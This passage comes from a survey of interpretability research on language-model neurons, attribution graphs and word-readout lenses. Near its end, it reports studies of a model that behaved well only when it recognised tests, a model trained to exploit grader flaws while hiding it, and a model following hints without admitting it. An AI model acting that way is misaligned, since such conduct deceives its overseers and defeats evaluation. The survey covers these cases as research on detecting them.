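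The other famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron stands for a single concept, but that concept is a shape, not an object. The neuron would then be easier to label, but an observer who saw it active in a robot would still have to check other neurons to find out whether the robot was facing a cat or a car.

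Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that later networks use to help their deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

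This is good evidence that the mess in InceptionV1's late layers came from a fault in its design. It is also surprising, because Gale and colleagues had predicted that selective neurons would be very unlikely just before a network's output. In their small networks, selective neurons nearly disappeared when the output had one unit for each class. The two standards differ, though, because a neuron that responds strongly to most cars and weakly to some lorries is easy to interpret but would fail the test of no overlap.

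*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if the concepts in the data are sparse, activations can't be negative, and there are enough neurons, the best code has individual neurons represent single concepts. If there are too few neurons, the best code is distributed. Cammarata agrees about large networks but not small ones, which he found merge related concepts into coarser ones. The difference may depend on whether the data contain coarser categories worth learning, as pictures of cars do.

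### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Unlike in InceptionV1, a neuron's activation in most current language models can be negative as well as positive, and the two signs can mean different things. Cammarata therefore counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

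He contrasts this with two results from 2023. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, one language model explained the neurons of another, and about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's loosest measure.

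The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure how much neurons have changed, because the models are different, the tools are better, and counting poles splits some mixed neurons into two clean halves. The standards for what counts as a single concept also differ. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, and he counts these as offshoots of one job. An automatic tool had given the same neuron several "unrelated jobs". Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

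Cammarata calls this kind of growth *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before. He says that even the least readable neurons he could find in the original design of InceptionV1 grew this way when he retrained it.

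This is an improvement on an arbitrary mixture, because a reader who knows one of a neuron's meanings has some chance of guessing the others. It still isn't one concept per unit in the localist's sense. If a robot's child neuron also responded to playgrounds and school buses, its meanings would be related, but the robot might have to stop for a child and only slow down for a playground, so an observer would need to know which of them had activated the neuron.

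Cammarata warns against treating 90 percent as precise, because the figure depends on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it and on what counts as one thing. When he looked more closely at some sets and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that the samples were small.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues had tested neurons by their effects before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, needs to make a verb agree with its subject, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The model has about 459,000 neurons at each position in the text.

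They took 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, held all the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, holding the chosen neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. With about 200 neurons chosen, almost all of the preference remained in the first test and almost none in the second.

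Earlier work found that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to measuring the output of each feed-forward layer, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution then eliminated the remaining difference.

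The connections between the neurons were less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to keep more than 80 percent of the preference. So an observer could list the neurons on a few pages but would have trouble following how they affect one another.

The same method works on a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to its answer. They chose 23 whose descriptions, written by another program, were especially meaningful, and sorted these neurons by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

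Researchers tested the groups by strengthening, weakening or reversing their activations. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected from the group's label. Changing the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

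These interventions are much better evidence than labels alone. But the labels were only approximate: one neuron in the Dallas group had a description that was mostly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responded to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions, so the explanation leaves out 234 others that contributed to the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

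### Predicting when a neuron will fire

In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts.

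Their first experiment tested whether weak activations matter. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. They report that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top 3 percent of its range or, for negative activations, the bottom 3 percent. If the weak activations in the robot example had as little effect, an observer could mostly ignore the postboxes.

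Tigges and colleagues then looked at what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally had a separate function related to tornadoes. They conclude that a neuron's important activations have a few functions, not that every neuron means one thing.

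The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the model's guesses about its strong activations, the guesses repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

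The 95 percent is limited evidence, because random text is usually easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and its description wrongly matches 5 percent of the rest. Searching a thousand passages with that description would return about 50 false matches and one real one. The experiment with substituted activations is more convincing, because the model could not have worked out from a vague description how strongly the neuron should fire at each word.

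DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons in networks that classify images and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the confusing ones. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on stronger activations, which they could also describe more precisely. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the first compares different neurons and the second compares strong and weak activations. Together they suggest that an observer should choose what to study by its effect, rather than start with the neurons that are easy to name.

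### Transcoder features that match neurons

To learn what transcoders had been finding, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and compared each feature with every neuron in the layer the transcoder imitated. They called a feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it read from and wrote to both nearly matched those of a single neuron.

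In the later layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 family, their share rose from 58 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in the largest. In the early layers of the models studied most closely, it was close to zero. So the features in a transcoder's account of a model's later layers often represent single neurons.

The neuron features were also more stable across training runs than the rest of the dictionary. When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from two different random starts, about 94 percent of its 8,100 neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with only about 9 percent of the remaining features. Two autoencoders or transcoders trained on the same data can therefore learn different features partly because many of the features that aren't neuron features depend on the training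 run.

But transcoders can find concepts that neurons miss. The researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron did so in 20.1 percent. A transcoder feature that matches a neuron fires only about a third as often as that neuron, so the transcoder may be picking out the neuron's clearer activations.

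### What a neuron adds

All of these studies have to deal with neurons that fire in unrelated contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) proposes labeling a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" in both. The existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

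Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than claiming that each neuron has only one meaning, but it may be enough for an observer who wants to explain a particular decision, since she only needs to know what the neuron contributed to that decision.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' result about weak activations came from a single model. Later in November, a little-known group called inneratom-ai posted a study of 23 open models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. For each model, the group measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were *dense*,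 meaning that every token passes through all their neurons.

In the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
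| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If this trend continues, better labels won't be enough to make large models readable. Even if every label were accurate, an observer reading one a minute without sleeping would need more than six months to get through the 286,000 that account for a single token.

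Inneratom-ai also questioned the original figure of 320 neurons out of 4,096, or 7.8 percent. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has an additional expert that processes every token, and they had kept all of that expert's neurons. If those neurons count too, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. Inneratom-ai reduced this to 12 percent for the same loss by ranking all the neurons together.

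Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so it has few chances to respond to anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

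For these counts, the group ranked neurons by how active they were, but a very active neuron can have little effect on a particular prediction. Choosing neurons by their effects, as Arora and colleagues did, might preserve the predictions with fewer of them. The group also did not test whether the neurons it kept had single meanings. It says it will test Cammarata's 90 percent next.

### A hunch, and less than 0.01 percent

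The essay's critics mostly doubted what it implied about understanding whole models. According to Newsroom America's summary of the October 19 *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic picture. He said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the state of the field. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

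Potts's criticism came three weeks before the paper by Tigges and colleagues gave the hunch some experimental support. Hilton's criticism is harder to answer with more labels, because researchers could know the main function of nine in ten neurons and still not know how the neurons work together to produce a plan or a lie.

The results may also depend on which texts the experiments used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) praised the Goodfire work but pointed out that one reason to study these models is to explain and predict harmful behavior in situations nobody has met before. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text may have another in an unusual situation. The patient with the Aniston cell had seen only a hundred pictures, and a collection of 10 billion tokens may likewise leave out the case that matters.

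### A meaning for each neuron, or a few neurons for each decision

This debate involves two claims, that each neuron has a meaning and that a few neurons explain a decision. The first bears on the meaning test, and the second on the path and on completeness. Either could be true without the other, since a network could use 286,000 perfectly labelled neurons for every word, or make a decision with ten neurons that nobody can describe.

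The 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues and the 286,000 of inneratom-ai are answers to different questions. Arora and colleagues asked why the model preferred "are" to "is". Most of what the model does after "The parents" supports both verbs equally, so they could hold that activity at its average and leave it out, just as Winikoff's contrastive explanations leave out the factors that two options share. In the forum study, the model had to keep nearly all of its ability to predict the next token, whatever that token was. For an agent, "why did it stop instead of going on?" is closer to the question about verbs, so the smaller number may be more relevant, although someone has to know which alternative to ask about.

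Small groups of neurons also explain only some of what a model does. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing the behaviors in advance. Using ten million prompts, they found groups of up to 128 neurons that often contributed to predictions together, then tested the groups on ten million new prompts. A group counted as explaining part of a prediction if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not.

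One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six layers containing them have 86,016 neurons in total. The researchers removed all but these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and the probability of the model's first choice changed by only 0.08 on average. Removing only the six changed it by 0.42.

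Few predictions were this simple. Only 10.3 percent of the new prompts had a group that explained the contribution of even one layer. The figure fell to 3.3 percent when the researchers required an explanation of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. The search may have missed small groups behind some of the other predictions, and some may not depend on small groups at all.

The six neurons are also hard to test one at a time. Their effects largely overlap, so removing any one of them does almost no damage, while removing several can change the result. Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stand for related concepts. With the hand-built robot, an observer could switch off the child unit and see whether the robot still stopped. In a trained network, she could switch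 off a correctly labelled neuron that had helped cause the decision, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it had played no part.

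## Tracing one decision through a trained network

Switching off a neuron and rerunning the network is the simplest kind of *intervention*. Researchers need interventions because a neuron's label doesn't show what the neuron did on a particular occasion. A neuron that responds to children may be active whenever a child is in view and still have no effect on whether the robot stops.

### Changing one activation

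To test a neuron, a researcher runs the network on some input and records the output. She then changes the neuron's activation, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the delivery robot's trained network scores each action, and "stop" leads "go on" by 3 points when a child is at the kerb. If setting the child neuron to zero cuts the lead to 1 point, the neuron accounted for 2 of the 3 points.

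Zero may be an unusual value for that neuron, in which case the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. *Patching* reduces this problem by using an activation copied from another run. The researcher could replace the child with a doll, run the network again, and copy the neuron's activation from that run into the run with the child. If the robot now keeps going, the neuron carried enough of the difference between the two scenes to change the decision.

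Interventions can also miss a cause even when neurons don't overlap. If a backup neuron adds 2 points whenever the child neuron is off, switching off the child neuron changes nothing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this *self-repair* among the reasons interventions don't give clean information.

In Llama 3.1 8B, testing the neurons at a single position one at a time would take about 459,000 reruns of the model, and testing every pair would take about 105 billion. Because so many reruns are impractical, researchers want a way to estimate all the effects at once and use interventions only to check the important ones.

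### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for tracing one decision through a trained network in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method produces an *attribution graph*, which maps how the features active on one prompt led to one token of output.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of cause and effect. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. The shorter chain is easier to read, but the model itself may use the longer one.

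Replacing the real layers with the transcoder often changes the model's answers. The researchers tested this on an 18-layer model, using only prompts that the model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With the largest transcoder, the next token matched the original model's on only half of these prompts. So for each prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as *error terms* that nobody can interpret.

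They also freeze the *attention patterns*, which record how much information the attention layers move to each position in the text from each earlier one. With the error terms added and the patterns frozen, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the substitute works in the same way as the original.

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

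A = a·w

where *a* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the combined weight of all the direct routes from *s* to *t*. The contributions to *t* add up to its total input, so if the total is 3 and *s* contributes 1.2, then *s* accounts for 40 percent of it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. *Pruning* the graph removes the features and connections that have little influence on the output. Heavier pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes (features, words and error terms), which accounted for 87 percent of the input to the nodes that mattered. The default setting left 55 nodes, which accounted for 70 percent, and a stricter one left 27, which accounted for 58 percent.

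A person then labels the remaining features and groups those with similar roles. The last step is to intervene on these groups in the original model, because the earlier steps describe the substitute model.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using 30 million features. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

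In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to output the name of a capital. Both groups activate "say Austin" features and also raise the score for "Austin" directly. Another connection runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

To see how much each route matters, the researchers convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and multiply the shares along each route. They do this by computer for the whole graph, but a simplified version with invented numbers fits on a page. Suppose that:

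- "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from "say Austin", 0.2 from Texas, 0.2 from "say a capital" and 0.1 from Dallas.
- "Say Austin" gets 0.5 from Texas, 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.2 from error terms.
- Texas gets 0.9 from Dallas and 0.1 from error terms.
- "Say a capital" gets all of its input from "capital".

| Route to "Austin" | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, directly | 0.1 | 0.100 |
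| Dallas, Texas | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Dallas, Texas, "say Austin" | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
| "capital", "say a capital" | 1 × 0.2 | 0.200 |
| "capital", "say a capital", "say Austin" | 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Error terms, by all routes | 0.100 + 0.045 | 0.145 |

Here Dallas has about four times as much influence through Texas (0.405) as through the shortcut (0.1), and 14.5 percent of the influence comes from sources nobody can identify.

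Lindsey and colleagues tested the real graph by pushing each group's activations below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

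The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorized "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to name California's capital. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

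Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. However, some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The experiments hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

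Other tests matched predictions less closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

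### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one reason a trace is incomplete. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder used an average of 235 features per token and still had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative of the smaller test model, 39 percent of the influence on the output came from error terms. Haiku also refused a malware request scrambled with odd capitals and misplaced letters, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace how the model had recognized the request.

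Freezing the attention patterns leaves a different gap in the graph. Asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, because that happened when attention selected the option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like this their graphs are "essentially useless". In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through the features that interact to produce them, and to add these explanations to the graphs.

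This gap is serious because an agent's decision often depends on which earlier text the model attended to. In ACT-R, the formula for a memory's activation shows why the robot recalled that the north gate closes on Sundays. A graph with frozen attention would show that the robot used this memory, but not why it used this memory rather than another.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can affect the output too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks about a person, and features for familiar names switch them off. If the model makes up facts about an unfamiliar person, it may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive when they should have been active. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin. Winikoff's coffee agent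 can cite an absence without such a comparison, since "Ann was not in her office" is one of the conditions in its plans.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the system computed, and the evidence that these graphs are faithful is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graph connected them, and the ranking correlated at 0.72 with the effects of removing the earlier feature in the real model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute and the real model pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew with each layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's nearby effects than for a long chain of effects.

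Finally, tracing is laborious. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that it takes a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token. At two hours each, explaining every token of a 1,000-token plan would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. AI agents can now carry out some of these investigations, but the error terms and gaps remain.

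### Reading words from the activity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a method that turns the activity at one layer into a ranked list of words. Someone who only wants to know which concepts are active in a model may be able to use this list instead of the whole graph.

Its starting point is a question about small changes: if the activity moved slightly in some direction, which words would the model become more likely to say, now or later in the text? The answer depends on the context. A slight push might raise the score for "spider" at a rate of 2 in a text about webs, 1 in a text about films and 0 in a recipe. The lens uses the average, here 1, taken over a thousand prompts. With *h* for the activity at a layer, this average is a matrix:

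J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Norm rescales the activity, W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one context, so the list shows what the activity generally makes the model more likely to say.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the word "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this word, the researchers swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the layers' activity. For example, if the activity contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction, they change these to 0.5 and 3 and leave the rest alone. The model then answers 6 instead of 8.

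Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed the number of legs. This order is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might contain a bit of "8".

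The researchers also tried the lens on a model that another team had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. On ordinary prompts, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for this model. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal.

Another experiment in the workspace paper shows why the list is not an account of the decision. The model read passages in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, although it affected only one of them. So the robot's readout could include "child" even if the child had nothing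 to do with why it stopped.

In the other experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines in the right place. It must have kept track of the width, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer. A cause can therefore be missing from the readout because the model is using it automatically.

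The lens has other limits that its makers acknowledge. It can list only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, which is the binding problem again. In about the first third of the network the words are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some lists make no sense.

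### Checking the lens

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), an outside reviewer invited by Anthropic reports that their group reproduced several of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. The reviewer was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. But the reviewer sees the lens as a way to come up with explanations rather than confirm them, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer also classes the lens with methods that reveal a model's variables, as distinct from methods that reveal how the model computes them.

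A reader of the review then tested the lens on a smaller Qwen model that sometimes followed a hint without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior, compared with 0.690 for a method that used only the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the reader could not conclude that the lens was better than reading the transcript. However, the lens did not produce the false alarms the reviewer had expected.

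*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reported a worse result. On one measure, the lens did worse than the *logit lens* in all 11 layers. The logit lens is an older method that applies W directly, without the averaging step. Using 150 text samples instead of 30 made little difference. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and may have little of the structure that the lens was designed to find. Even so, someone applying the lens to a new model should first check that it works there.

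By October there was an improved version, the *J++ lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts a layer's activity into clusters, computes an average for each, and mostly discards clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious words and borrows a change from the R-lens, another variant, which according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* gives cleaner results in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. That makes the list a better guide to what the model computed, but the Spanish experiment would still need an intervention to show which words mattered.

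### Asking a model about activity

Anthropic announced *activation oracles* in December 2025, describing them as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. They answer in sentences, so an investigator could ask whether the robot thinks the figure at the kerb is alive and get an answer that a list of single words could not express.

The workspace paper says that methods of this kind can describe relationships the lens can't, but they need far more resources and also risk *confabulation*, meaning a plausible answer with no basis in the activity. Suppose an oracle is trained on a thousand of the robot's stops, 900 of which were for children. An oracle that ignored the activity and always answered "a child" would be right 90 percent of the time. It would give the same answer just as fluently when the robot stopped because of a low battery.

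An oracle can score well on familiar cases without using the network's activity. A better test is to keep the question the same, swap in activity from a battery stop, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can also plant a secret in one model and ask the oracle the same questions about that model and an ordinary one. If it reports a secret in both, it isn't getting the answer from the activity.

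The reader who tested the lens on the hint-following model had also trained several networks to describe the model's activity in words. When the reader removed the model's chain of thought, these networks gave the same answer regardless of the activity, while the lens still gave a weak signal. This was one person's experiment on one model, but a network that has learned which answers are usually right would be expected to fail this way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when such a tool produces an explanation, nobody can trace which part of the activity led to it, so the observer has two networks to explain.

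The lens is a fixed calculation, so any invented story of this kind comes from the person reading its output. A reader who sees "fake", "secretly" and "trick" has to supply the sentence that connects them, and may supply the wrong one.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and in December it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Dictionaries still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Most existing methods also struggled with the behavior that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and agents using tools.

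The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nobody had a full account of how the model recognized tests.

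DeepMind's researchers now choose a concrete task, try the simplest methods first, and judge a method by whether it helps. They describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't say everyone should stop pursuing it. In the discussion of the post, one critic objected that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by its performance on tasks will gradually push out work whose purpose is understanding.

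This objection has some merit for agents. Subtracting a direction can show that a model behaves differently when it no longer recognizes a test, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a particular file needs an explanation of that one action.

Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge limits in their own tools. Ameisen and colleagues say that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand and are hard to turn into a short account of what the model did. The workspace paper describes the Jacobian lens as a natural tool for checking whether models are safe, but warns that it gives only an approximate and incomplete picture.

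### The Dallas question in a hand-built agent

A Soar agent could answer the Dallas question with two memory entries, "Dallas, state, Texas" and "Texas, capital, Austin", and a rule for each step. Its trace would show one rule using the first entry to find Texas and another using the second to find Austin. If someone deleted the second entry, the agent would reach an impasse and the trace would show what was missing.

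The trace does much better than the attribution graph on the path test. It records the rules that ran, whereas the graph describes a substitute for the model and needs experiments to connect it to the original. The trace takes about a minute to read. It also shows definitively whether the agent has a shortcut rule that leads straight from Dallas to Austin. Claude used the shortcut and the step through Texas at the same time, and the graph can only estimate how much each contributed.

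Soar can learn shortcuts too. If it learned a rule that goes directly from Dallas to Austin, the next trace would no longer include Texas. The trace would still pass the completeness test, because Texas played no part the second time. An attribution graph isn't guaranteed to pass, even when every label in it is right, because its error terms may contain a cause.

The hand-built agent can answer only for cities in its memory, while Claude can answer for places nobody entered by hand. If a builder used a language model to add missing entries such as "Dallas, state, Texas", the agent's trace would end at the added entry. Tracing the entry's origin would require an attribution graph of the language model, which would contain error terms and treat attention patterns as fixed.

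## Training networks to give each concept its own unit

A network that learned from data but kept each concept in its own unit might be as easy to trace as a Soar agent and contain as much knowledge as Claude. Researchers have tried to build one by restricting how many connections or neurons a network can use, making it reason through a layer of named concepts, or penalizing it for spreading its attention. Each method reduces accuracy or requires more computing power or human labor, and some make the network only slightly easier to read.

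### A network with most of its weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which almost every weight is zero. They started with an ordinary dense network. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

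This rule encourages separate units for concepts, even though it doesn't refer to concepts, because it makes connections scarce. If a network spreads "child" over ten neurons, each later neuron that uses the concept needs ten connections, instead of the one it would need if a single neuron stood for "child".

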